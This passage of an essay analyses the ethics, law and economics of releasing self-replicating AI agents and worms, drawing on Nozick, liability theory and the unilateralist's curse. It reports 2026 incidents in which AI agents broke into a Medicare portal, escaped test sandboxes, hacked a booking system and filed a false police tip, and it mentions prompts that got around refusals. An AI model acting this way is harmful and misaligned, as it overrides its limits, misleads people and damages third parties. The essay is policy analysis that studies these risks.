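A deployer who cannot ask everyone affected for consent might offer to pay for any damage instead. The philosopher Robert Nozick examined this idea in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that people have strong rights over themselves and their property, and asked why a society should ever prohibit someone from crossing the boundaries these rights set if that person pays full compensation.

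One of Nozick's answers is that full compensation only returns victims to where they were before, so the whole gain goes to the person who took without asking. In a voluntary sale, the owner can hold out for a share of it. If a deployer makes $500 from the dental practice's server and pays the practice $200 to cover its loss, the practice is fully compensated but has lost the chance to charge $350.

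Nozick's other answer is that compensating victims doesn't address fear. If assault were legal for anyone who compensated the victim, people would still fear it, and those who were never attacked would get nothing for their fear. Releasing a self-replicating agent could cause similar uncompensated harm. A hospital might take its systems offline for a day after hearing that an agent is spreading. If no copy reaches the hospital, it would receive nothing for the disruption under a rule that compensates only the owners of infected machines.

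Nozick recognised that risk is harder for a theory of rights to handle. Almost everything people do carries some chance of hurting a stranger, so banning every risk that people haven't consented to would forbid driving. But small risks can add up. If an agent gives each of a billion device owners a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $5,000, the expected loss is five cents per person, which hardly anyone would bother to refuse. Yet about 10,000 people would lose $5,000 each, for a total of $50 million. Nozick considered permitting risky acts if the actor compensates anyone who is hurt, but he gave no exact threshold above which a risk should be prohibited.

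He also thought that a community can owe compensation to the people it restricts. If it stops someone with epilepsy from driving, it should make up for the disadvantage, because that person might never have had an accident. It owes nothing to someone it stops from playing Russian roulette on others. On this reasoning, a ban on ordinary AI agents would call for some compensation to the people who depend on them, but a ban on releasing worms would not. Cases in between are harder, such as that of a security researcher who needs to study replication and can do so only at greater expense in an isolated network.

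Nozick used this principle to defend a minimal state. As the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains, he argued that a dominant protection agency could stop people from enforcing their own rights if it compensated them, because private enforcement would cause danger and fear. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that this justification fails at every step. If Warren is right, the case for a minimal state is weaker, but the observations about unfair division and uncompensated fear don't depend on that case.

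### Three kinds of protection for a device owner

Calabresi and Melamed classify legal rights by what another person must do to acquire them, such as getting the owner's permission or paying compensation. Each form of protection would leave the owner of a device that an agent has taken over in a different position.

Under a property rule, nobody may take a right without buying it at a price its holder accepts. The dental practice could refuse any offer for the use of its server, for any reason. If someone used it anyway, the practice could ask a court to stop them, and the state could prosecute.

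Under a liability rule, someone may take a right without the holder's permission if they pay a price set by a court or another public body. Governments acquire land for roads this way. The holder cannot refuse, even if they value the right at more than the official price. For the owner of a TV box, the payment could be tiny. Two million boxes have about the computing power of 40 data-centre processors, which together rent for $100–160 an hour, so one box's computing has a market value of roughly 44 to 70 cents a year. If the copy made the box draw an extra five watts all year, the electricity alone would cost about $6.60 at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. An operator who had to cover that bill would do better to rent a processor, so hijacking boxes for their computing power makes commercial sense mainly because someone else pays for the electricity.

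If a right is inalienable, the holder can't sell it even to a willing buyer. Calabresi and Melamed point out that this restriction can protect outsiders whom a sale would injure. Their example is a landowner who sells to a polluter and so harms the neighbours. Likewise, an owner who willingly rents a server to a replicating agent endangers everyone the agent attacks from it. They argue that when no buyer would pay a charge large enough to cover the damage to outsiders, a ban is simpler than setting up a system to calculate the charge. The law could therefore forbid people to host certain agents, with or without payment.

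Calabresi and Melamed's usual reason for choosing a liability rule is that negotiation costs too much. A worm's owner could argue that two million people were too many to ask, so paying them afterwards should be enough. One can answer this with Calabresi and Melamed's comparison of thieves and drivers. Drivers can't bargain with the people they might hit because they don't know who those people will be, whereas a thief knows what they intend to take and could have offered to buy it. Like the driver, someone who releases a worm doesn't know who the victims will be, but if they want computing power, they can rent a processor from a willing seller for a few dollars an hour. Calabresi and Melamed add that a thief who only had to pay the value of the goods could turn every property rule into a liability rule at will, which is why criminal penalties exceed the victim's loss.

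An accidental release is closer to a car crash. The deployer didn't mean to take anything and had nobody in particular to negotiate with, so compensation afterwards may be the most an owner can get. How much care the deployer should have taken is a separate question.

### The worm that tried to help

In August 2003 the Blaster worm was spreading through a flaw in Microsoft Windows that Microsoft had patched almost four weeks earlier. A week after Blaster appeared, someone released a second worm, Welchia, also known as Nachi, which entered machines through the same flaw. According to RCPmag's *White Hat Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (2003), Welchia tried to delete Blaster and download Microsoft's patch. It therefore had as good a claim to be welcome as any program that copies itself onto machines uninvited.

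Welchia did considerable damage. RCPmag reported that the security company Symantec rated its severity 4 out of 5 and warned that it made some machines unstable and weakened the security of every machine it infected by installing a file-transfer server. Weaver (2003), a computer scientist at Berkeley, shared with a security mailing list a press report that Welchia had made three quarters of the US Navy and Marine Corps network unusable. Weaver thought this should end the argument for defensive worms.

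Welchia's author programmed the worm to start removing itself from infected machines in January 2004. In *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* (2004), the network operator Brent Van Dussen estimated that only 20–30% of those machines had been cleaned before then. Many of the other owners probably did not know the worm was there, so leaving it in place does not show that they approved of it.

Bad engineering caused some of this damage, and a better worm might have avoided it. In *Benevolent Worms*, security expert Schneier (2008) objects to the method itself. Worms appeal to people who want machines patched because a worm can force the patch on users, which avoids the long work of persuading them to install it. Schneier considers this a terrible idea because patching someone's machine without their consent is wrong even if the patch is good.

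Vesselin Bontchev, a virus researcher at the University of Hamburg, set out the problems nine years before Welchia. For *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, first presented at a 1994 conference, Bontchev asked members of an online forum why they distrusted the idea and sorted their answers into twelve objections. Half are technical. For example, the author can't control where the virus goes or recall it to fix a bug, and an ordinary program could usually do the same job. The others include altering people's data without authorisation, giving attackers a vehicle for their own code, and destroying users' trust in their machines.

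Asking permission at the moment of infection doesn't solve the problem. Bontchev imagines a hospital computer that has to run an urgent program, but a virus is waiting for someone to click "yes", and a patient dies because of the delay. He proposes instead a program that stays off a computer unless an administrator sends it a digitally signed invitation. The program proves its identity in return, and the administrator can remove it at any time. Bontchev's most successful example is antivirus software that updates itself across a company's own network. An employee can refuse the update, but the company then blocks that computer from connecting.

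This design answers most of the objections, but it gives up the reach that made Welchia attractive, because owners who neglect their updates are unlikely to invite a program that installs them. The best remaining argument for entering their machines is that an infected computer attacks other people, so its owner is imposing external harm too. This argument rests on protecting third parties, and whoever makes it needs the authority to do so. A government that removes malware from private machines under a court order can claim some collective consent, but Welchia's anonymous author had none.

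### Consent to a release that spreads

Biologists have faced a related problem with gene drives, which are genetic changes that an organism passes to most or all of its offspring instead of the usual half. A gene drive can therefore spread through a wild population after a small release. Mosquitoes carrying one could reduce malaria, but a villager who objects can't keep them out the way a system administrator can decline Bontchev's invitation.

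*Gene Drives on the Horizon*, a 2016 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to support releasing gene-drive organisms into the environment, and recommended testing in phases, starting in the laboratory. It distinguished communities living near a release site from stakeholders with a direct professional or personal interest, and both from wider publics with less direct concerns. It held that the outcome of engaging with these groups could matter as much as the scientific results in deciding whether to go ahead. This is closer to collective consent than to giving every resident a veto.

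The phased approach to gene drives transfers only in part to software agents. A gene drive has a release site, and the species, its habitat and its generation time limit its spread, so researchers know roughly whom to consult first and have time to do it. A software agent can cross an ocean in minutes, and there is no obvious local community to consult. People who release one deliberately also have no wish to consult anybody. The phased approach makes more sense for researchers and companies, who can keep a replicating agent in an isolated network until they have shown that they can stop it.

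### Might most replicators be welcome?

Some commentators expect most self-replicating agents to be beneficial. Fraud, theft and blackmail are a small part of the economy compared with trade that benefits both sides. An agent that needs to pay for its servers would therefore usually do best by selling something useful, such as programming or translation, and it could charge much less than a person. If this pattern continues, people will meet far more agents they want to trade with than agents that rob them. The popularity of OpenClaw, despite its security risks, suggests that these agents would have plenty of willing customers.

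This prediction is reasonable for agents that must pay for their own computing power, but less convincing for agents that can steal it. An honest copy must earn enough to cover its rent before it can afford another copy, while a copy on a stolen server can devote all its effort to spreading. Email is a discouraging precedent. Although most business is honest, spam made up most of the world's email for years because sending another million messages cost almost nothing.

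Self-replicating agents could do more harm than good even if a large majority of them are friendly. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of agents each create $10 of value and the other 5% each do $500 of damage. The result is a net loss of $15.50 per agent. Judging the overall effect therefore requires an estimate of how much damage the harmful agents do, as well as the proportion that are friendly.

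The parties to a trade consent only for themselves. A customer may be happy with a cheap translation from an agent that runs on a dental practice's server without permission, but the practice still pays for the electricity. If the agent instead rents its server from a willing provider, pays its bills and stays off other people's machines, the objection about consent largely disappears. The case for welcoming self-replicating agents as trading partners is therefore strongest for those that ask permission before they copy themselves.

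## Why a deployer takes too little care

A deployer who means no harm can still let a self-replicating agent escape. Precautions make this less likely, such as testing the agent on an isolated network, limiting the passwords it can access and paying someone to read its logs. The deployer pays for these precautions, but much of the benefit goes to strangers whose machines don't get infected. Economists use a simple model of accidents to predict how much care someone in this position will take.

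### The model of care

Let x be the deployer's spending on care, p(x) the probability of a harmful release at that level of spending, and H the total harm a release would do. The deployer bears a share s of the harm, for example through damages or lost business, and the rest is an externality. A deployer who counts only their own costs chooses x to minimise

x + p(x)sH

while the best choice for society minimises

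x + p(x)H

Suppose that spending x million dollars on precautions leaves a 0.1e^(-x) risk of a release, where e is about 2.718. With no precautions the risk is 10%. The first million cuts it to 3.7% and the second to 1.4%, so each million reduces the risk by less than the one before. Suppose also that a release would do $1 billion of harm, of which the deployer would bear 2%, or $20 million.

The deployer then minimises x + 2e^(-x). Extra spending pays for itself until 2e^(-x) falls to 1, which happens at x = ln 2, or about $0.69 million. Society would minimise x + 100e^(-x), which gives x = ln 100, or about $4.6 million. The table compares these choices with taking no care, in millions of dollars.

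| Spending on care | Risk of release | Expected harm | Expected cost to the deployer | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 0.69 (deployer's choice) | 5% | 50 | 1.7 | 50.7 |
| 4.6 (best for society) | 0.1% | 1 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

By spending only $0.69 million, the deployer saves about $2.9 million and adds about $48 million to other people's expected losses. With this risk curve, a deployer with less than $10 million at stake spends nothing, one with $20 million at stake leaves a risk of 1 in 20, and one with $1 billion at stake leaves a risk of 1 in 1,000.

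The size of the gap depends on these figures, which are only illustrative. If one easy precaution, such as unplugging a test machine from the internet, removed nearly all the risk, even a deployer who bore 2% of the harm would probably take it. The model also describes only accidents, since someone who releases a worm on purpose isn't trying to prevent its release.

### How little the owner of an infected device loses

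A deployer's share of the harm is hard to measure before a serious release. Researchers have better estimates for the owners of hijacked devices, who also decide how much care to take. In September 2016, someone used Mirai, a botnet that took over devices with factory-set passwords, to knock the security journalist Brian Krebs's website offline for nearly four days. The attack came from about 24,000 devices, mostly security cameras and video recorders.

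*rIoT*, a study by Kim Fong, Kurt Hepler, Rohit Raghavan and Peter Rowland of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated what this had cost the owners. The researchers infected several devices with a contained version of Mirai and measured the extra electricity and data the devices used. Their method put the attack's total cost to owners at about $324,000, or $13.50 per device (KrebsOnSecurity, 2018).

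Krebs suspected that even this estimate was too high. The extra electricity cost almost nothing, so most of the estimate was for data, and many customers pay nothing more when their devices send more of it. The researchers accepted that the cost might never appear on an owner's bill, but replied that internet providers have to supply the capacity and may eventually raise their fees.

Other people lost much more. Akamai, which had been protecting the site for free, estimated that continuing would have cost millions of dollars. If the figure were $2.4 million, it would come to $100 for each device in the attack, and an owner who lost $13.50 would have borne about 12% of the combined loss. The attacker had paid a few hundred dollars to rent the devices.

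An owner therefore has little financial reason to change a password, even though doing so takes only minutes. The study measured one attack by a conventional botnet. An agent that ran a language model on a device might use more electricity or noticeably slow it, and an agent that stole the owner's money would give the owner a stronger reason to secure the device. But if the agent only used the device to attack others, the owner's incentive would probably be about as weak as it was with Mirai.

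### Deployers who cannot pay

Making the deployer liable for all the harm, which would raise s to 100%, does not close the gap if the deployer cannot pay for all of it. Suppose the deployer has only $20 million. A court can award $1,000 million, but the victims can collect no more than $20 million, so the deployer again minimises x + 2e^(-x), spends $0.69 million and leaves a 5% risk.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this effect. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability for an accident the same as a $30,000 one, because they lose everything either way. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof.

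Shavell identifies two consequences. People take too little care, and they take up dangerous activities they ought to avoid altogether, as when an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. In the agent example above, running the agent costs the deployer about $1.7 million in care and expected liability. An agent that earns $2 million therefore looks worth running to the deployer, although its expected cost to everyone is about $50.7 million.

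The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes injurers pay only if they took less than the required care. Meeting the standard then removes the liability instead of just making it less likely. If the standard is $4.6 million of care, a deployer will meet it once their assets exceed about $368 million. Under strict liability, where the injurer pays regardless of care, a deployer with that much would spend only $3.6 million. But the negligence rule would not change the behavior of the deployer with $20 million, who would still rather spend $0.69 million on care and risk losing everything.

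Shavell assumes that care takes effort or causes inconvenience, rather than using up money that a court could have taken. MacMinn points out in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) that the result depends partly on this assumption. If the deployer in the example has to pay for care out of the same $20 million, the best level of care rises only slightly, to about $0.71 million.

Self-replicating agents fit this analysis unusually well because a deployer can do great harm with little money. A suitable processor rents for a dollar or two an hour, but damage on the scale of NotPetya's would bankrupt most companies, let alone a hobbyist. Rules on minimum assets and compulsory insurance, which Shavell examined in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), are attempts to deal with parties who can't pay for the harm they cause.

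### Copies that nobody can trace

A rich deployer can also escape paying if nobody identifies them. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, separates this problem from being unable to pay, though economists often treated the two as the same. A deployer with ample assets and a 2% chance of being identified expects to pay $20 million after a release, so they take the same care as the deployer in the first example. If a deployer has only $20 million and a 50% chance of being identified, the expected payment falls to $10 million and the deployer spends nothing on care.

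Larger awards, such as punitive damages, can make up for a low chance that the deployer is caught, but they don't help if the deployer can't pay them.

An agent's copies are hard to trace. An open-weight model's file doesn't record who ran it, and when a copy attacks from a stolen server, the victim sees the address of another victim. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) list attribution among the unsolved research problems for systems of interacting AI agents. They also warn that agents may coordinate in ways that look like ordinary traffic, even to an observer who can read every message. Much of their work anticipates threats that are not yet common, so it doesn't show how often investigators would fail to trace a copy.

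People who release conventional malware are only sometimes punished. Courts convicted Robert Morris and Mirai's creators, but Welchia's creator stayed anonymous. According to KrebsOnSecurity, many investigations of attacks like the one in 2016 go nowhere because the targets don't come forward, and prosecutors often need to show losses of $50,000–100,000 to justify a federal case. People who have each lost a few dollars, perhaps without noticing, are unlikely to supply that evidence.

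### Harm that comes to light late

Deployers give less weight to a loss in the distant future than to one next month. If a deployer discounts the future at 10% a year, a loss ten years away counts for 39% of its size. Discounting has only a moderate effect on someone who would have to pay the full $1,000 million, who would still spend about $3.7 million on care. But a deployer with $20 million at stake would treat the loss as $7.7 million, too little to justify any spending. By the time the harm appears, the deployer may also have closed down, or may have deleted the logs that would prove what happened.

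Two incidents in 2026, neither involving replication, show how long outsiders can go without hearing that an agent has affected them, even when a large company runs it.

On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It got the server to run commands without a password, then read some internal files and created a small test file. An agent trying to replicate could use this kind of access, but this one installed no copy of itself, and OpenAI found no sign that it had kept any access.

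OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on September 10, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its staff learned of it. The government was slow too. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

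Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the delay utterly unacceptable. But he called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data.

The other incident began on July 18. Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model used the page's tip form to report that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, though the page contained no description. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved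 murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

The police knew nothing about the false tip for 81 days. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. If it had reached detectives, they might have spent time on a witness who didn't exist.

Both incidents show that a deployer with detailed logs and a large staff can take weeks or months to discover what its own agent did, though neither is evidence that a company took less care because it expected the harm to surface late. Both did little damage, but a delay of 80 days would matter far more with a replicating agent, which could double many times before anyone outside the company heard of it.

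### Competitive pressure

Competition can make care cost each company more than it costs all of them together. Testing takes time as well as money, and a company that delays a product may lose customers to a faster rival. Suppose that each $1 million of care also costs the deployer $1 million in profits that go to competitors. The deployer now minimises 2x + 2e^(-x) and spends nothing on care. Since the competitors gain what the deployer loses, the best level of care for society is still about $4.6 million.

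The best evidence comes from the market for cheap connected devices. The Internet Society explains in *The Economics of Trust* that security by design requires specialised skills and can slow a product down, so manufacturers tend to put low cost and a quick launch first. The Berkeley researchers point out that buyers who can't judge a device's security will choose by price, which leaves a careful manufacturer with higher costs and no more sales. *The Economics of Consumer IoT Security* (2019) also traces weak security to economic causes more than technical ones.

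Mirai's methods still work largely unchanged on home routers, cameras and video recorders nearly ten years after its source code leaked, according to *Mirai and Its Heirs*, by the security firm Censys. Some of this may reflect how long people keep old devices, but after ten years of warnings, manufacturers would probably have made more progress if they had to pay for the damage from the attacks.

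The comparison with AI agents is imperfect. Unlike someone buying a $55 TV box, a large business buying agents can demand tests and hire experts to examine them. Direct evidence that competition has led AI deployers to cut precautions is also harder to obtain, because companies rarely disclose which tests they skipped.

### Overconfidence

The other causes lead a deployer to take too little care even when they know the true risk, but a deployer may also underestimate it. Suppose a deployer can pay for all the harm and expects to, but believes the risk is a tenth of its true level. They will spend $2.3 million on precautions and leave a true risk of 1%, ten times the level that would be best for society. Higher damages would push them to spend more, but an independent test of the agent would address the mistake itself.

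The clearest recent evidence comes from Anthropic's supposedly offline tests, described earlier, in which models broke into real systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic noticed these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January. It then screened about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

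The Philadelphia incident involved a smaller misjudgement. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes, the instructions did not forbid submitting forms. Nobody seems to have foreseen that an ordinary form could cause a problem. Morris similarly misjudged his worm's reinfection rate.

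These examples show that capable people can be wrong about whether they have contained a program. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because a deployer whose confidence was justified has no incident to report. Even if most deployers judge the risk well, one who misjudges it is enough to cause a release.

### What pushes deployers towards more care

Many deployers have reasons to take care besides avoiding damages. A company whose agent attacked hospitals might lose customers, staff and investors. If a release would also cost the deployer in the first example $500 million in lost business, they would have $520 million at stake, spend about $4 million on care and leave a risk of about 0.2%. Concern for reputation alone would then close most of the gap.

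OpenAI and Anthropic behaved as if their reputations mattered. After the Medicare breach became public, OpenAI apologised and set up an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a new system that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

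Both companies made these changes after something had gone wrong, so the changes are better evidence that publicity leads to repairs than that fear of it prevents accidents. The companies may also have wanted to head off new laws or to do the right thing. Concern for reputation can also discourage disclosure, since a company that keeps quiet may avoid bad publicity. In these cases, though, the companies themselves told the agency and the police, who seem not to have known what had happened before then. An anonymous deployer would have had no reason to tell them.

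Customers' demands are a less reliable restraint, because customers bargain for their own safety, not that of strangers. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an agent to get a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The customer got what they asked for, and only the person who lost their place had any reason to want a more careful agent. A business that could be sued over its agent's behaviour is more likely to insist on safeguards, which also protect outsiders.

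Deployers also face risks themselves. An escaping agent starts on its deployer's network, where it can use up computing time, damage files or steal passwords before it reaches anyone else. An established company has much to lose there and is easy to sue. Axios reports that OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits over alleged harms from ChatGPT, and that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked it to preserve documents about an incident involving the model library Hugging Face. Someone running an agent on a single rented server has less to lose, because they can wipe the server and stop using it.

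Professional norms can make researchers careful even when carelessness would go undetected. Researchers may isolate a worm because their colleagues expect it, or because they would feel terrible if it reached a hospital. Such norms may partly explain the precautions Guan and colleagues took with their worm. The norms are strongest among people who trained in the field and want to keep working in it. A hobbyist can download the same model without having met anyone who would object to carelessness, and may not know what precautions a professional would take.

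## Why many independent actors make a harmful release likely

Even if nearly every deployer took proper care, one careless deployer could release a self-replicating agent, and the others might be unable to undo the release. Something similar happened in Australia in 1859. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, and one of them, a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two from England. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

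When many actors can each take a harmful step alone, one of them is likely to take it by mistake, even if they all mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem and uses Austin's rabbits as an example.

### How well-meaning actors produce a bad result

The argument assumes that several actors can each take some step without the others' help or permission. Each cares about the common good and will act only if the step seems to do more good than harm. The step's true value is the same whoever takes it, but nobody knows that value, so each actor relies on an estimate that may be too high or too low. Only one actor has to act for the outcome to occur, just as one person could introduce rabbits from England to Australia even if nine others decided against it.

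The most optimistic actor therefore decides for everyone, even if the group is sensible on average. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

If each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, and their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is

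P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of a hundred independent actors has a 1% chance of making a harmful release, the probability that none of them does is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one release. To keep the total risk below 1%, each actor's chance would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

Bostrom and colleagues derive p from the size of the actors' errors. Suppose the true value of a release is −1, and each actor's estimate has a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead if their error is larger than +1, which happens 16% of the time. With five independent actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%, even though nobody is selfish or biased towards optimism. If the true value were −3, only about one actor in 740 would go ahead, but among a thousand actors the chance that at least one does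 is 74%.

Nobody knows how many people could release a self-replicating agent, but the number is probably growing. Air and colleagues note that every model that completed their test is publicly available, and that the smaller ones are of a size that Epoch AI, a research group, expects to run on a high-end consumer graphics card. At the reproduction number of 1.32 used earlier, about 45% of releases would die out by chance, which would lower the hundred actors' risk of a lasting outbreak from 63% to about 42%.

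### Remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards acting. One way to follow it is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone decides, so that the optimists might learn what the others have noticed.

Actors who can't communicate can still correct their own estimates. If only one actor wants to go ahead, all the others have considered the question and decided against it, which is evidence that the one is mistaken. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious this should make each actor when steps are as likely to be good as bad. With two actors, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. At a true value of −1, this rule cuts the four actors' risk of a release from 50% to 9%. A release worth +1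 would still happen 94% of the time. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues from this that the curse does not affect every kind of actor. But few people who are about to release something will estimate how many others could have done it and adjust their threshold to match.

Under the remaining approach, actors keep their own opinions but defer to the group when they act. They might follow an existing law or custom, hold a majority vote, or, where a vote is impossible, go ahead only if they expect most of those able to act would approve. Bostrom and colleagues note that even letting the tallest person decide would help, because height is unrelated to optimism.

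The table compares several rules for five actors with independent errors, using the same normal distribution as before.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful release (value −1) goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial release (value +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | 99.99% |
| One arbitrary member decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Act on the average of all five estimates | 1% | 99% |
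| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Scientists have sometimes made decisions about research as a group. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

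### Applying the remedies to self-replicating agents

A group can reconsider a decision to hold back, but it may be unable to reverse a release. Majority voting is therefore much less safe than the table suggests. If five actors voted every month for two years, and their errors were independent each time, a 3% chance per vote of wrongly approving the release would grow to 53% over the whole period. Real voters would remember their earlier reasons, so the risk would grow more slowly, but enthusiasts can keep asking for another vote until they win. For an irreversible step, a group could require a larger majority or several separate votes in favour.

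Sharing information can also be dangerous. People may need to see a worm's code to judge whether publishing it is safe, but showing it to everyone with a stake in the decision would amount to publishing it. In an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) suggest that experts could instead imagine how outsiders would vote if they had the information. This is reasonable, but the experts may imagine outsiders who agree with them.

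The remedies also do nothing about people who intend harm. A criminal who releases a worm to collect ransoms hasn't misjudged its value to society and won't be deterred by how researchers would vote. The unilateralist's curse strictly applies only to actors who want the common good, but with malicious actors too, the chance that at least one releases an agent rises with their number. If a million people had the skill and equipment to release an agent, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so maliciously in a given year, the chance of at least one malicious release that year would be 63%.

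Some well-meaning people won't accept the group's authority either. Suppose 90 of the hundred actors in the first example defer to a group that never approves a release. If the other ten each keep their 1% chance of going ahead, the total risk falls from 63% to 10%. But people who refuse to defer may be the ones most eager to act. If each of the ten has a 10% chance, the total risk is 65%, slightly higher than the original 63%. The microbiologists' pause succeeded among scientists who could identify and meet one another. An anonymous hobbyist with a graphics card has no such ties to the group, which is one reason to consider imposing its decision by law, for example through licensing.

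National laws may only move the problem from individual actors to countries, because the country that judges a release most favourably is the most likely to allow it. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether a group should give a vote to a member who plans to ignore the result. In their example, five countries can each alter the climate. Four promise to obey a vote, while the fifth intends to proceed regardless. Letting the fifth vote seems unfair, since it would influence the others without being bound by the result. Excluding it might encourage countries to commit to obeying the vote, but wouldn't stop it from acting.

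It is also unclear who else should vote. A vote among people able to build a replicating agent would leave out those who decided it was too dangerous and never learned how, so the result would probably lean towards release. It would also leave out nearly all the third parties. Including everyone affected would be fairer, but most of the world's device owners have never considered the question, and an election would take far longer than a release.

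### Cases where acting alone is right

Deferring to the group can suppress valuable acts. In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most others with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that history poses a problem for their principle of deferring to the group, since mavericks have been behind much of what people now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, cites this concession in arguing against the principle.

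One reply is that people remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed. Another is that past scholars were far too deferential for other reasons, and the curse may have happened to offset this. If so, whether to counteract the curse now depends on whether people are still too deferential. They may not be in fields that reward originality and being first, as much of science does.

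We can also learn little about replicating agents from the historical record. Most celebrated acts of defiance spread an idea, which people could examine and reject. The owner of a server gets no such choice when an agent copies itself onto it. A release is therefore more like Austin's rabbits than Ellsberg's leak, and conformity's poor record in politics or science is weak evidence that people should release worms.

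The objection is much stronger when the act is a warning. Suppose an engineer learns that a company's agent has escaped, and the engineer's colleagues vote to keep quiet while they investigate. Under a rule that counts only the votes of people able to disclose the escape, the engineer should say nothing, although the owners of the infected machines would want to know at once. Bostrom and colleagues suggest widening the vote to include outsiders, which would help here. In the 2013 version, they also concede that the principle could strengthen groups that are already powerful, such as a criminal cartel whose members would otherwise defect. A few large AI companies could likewise invoke it against independent researchers who want to publish evidence of danger.

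In the table, requiring everyone's consent blocks nearly all harmful releases, but it also blocks a beneficial one 58% of the time, because the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto held by each permanent member of the UN Security Council. If five organisations all had to approve a tool for removing a worm, one mistaken refusal could leave the worm running.

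The calculations also assume that people make their mistakes independently. But deployers may read the same safety tests, use the same software to isolate their agents, or ask the same few AI models for advice. If the five actors' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 58% to about 41%. If they all made the same error, it would be 16%, however many actors there were. Shared errors also make the remedies less effective. Bostrom and colleagues note that majority voting can tolerate some correlation, but if everyone makes the same mistake, a vote will approve a harmful release 16% of the time instead of 3%. This is a reason to get advice from people who use different methods.

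### Publishing a worm or withholding it

Researchers who build a replicating agent also have to decide how much to publish. The two leading experiments of 2026 ended in opposite choices.

Air and colleagues published their full experimental infrastructure, including the prompts, set-up scripts and deliberately vulnerable websites, along with records of the runs. They do not defend this choice in the main text of their paper, but facts they report there support it. The models and the harnesses for the Qwen agents were already public, and a method of breaking into the practice websites would not directly give access to a real company's server. Other researchers can also rerun the tests on newer models and see whether they get similar success rates. But the published prompts include the framings that got around some refusals, and the working scripts would save an imitator some time.

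Guan and colleagues kept their worm's code within the research team and left out of their paper details of how the agent reasons and which tools it uses. They wanted to give other scientists enough evidence to assess the threat without giving criminals much help, and they considered how much each omission would hinder researchers' understanding of the worm. Before publishing, they consulted several offices at the University of Toronto and told Canadian government bodies about the threat. They plan to release the test network and are working with the university on a way to give vetted researchers access to the code. According to Mogensen (2026) in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads*, the team believes the prototype could help the world prepare for such malware.

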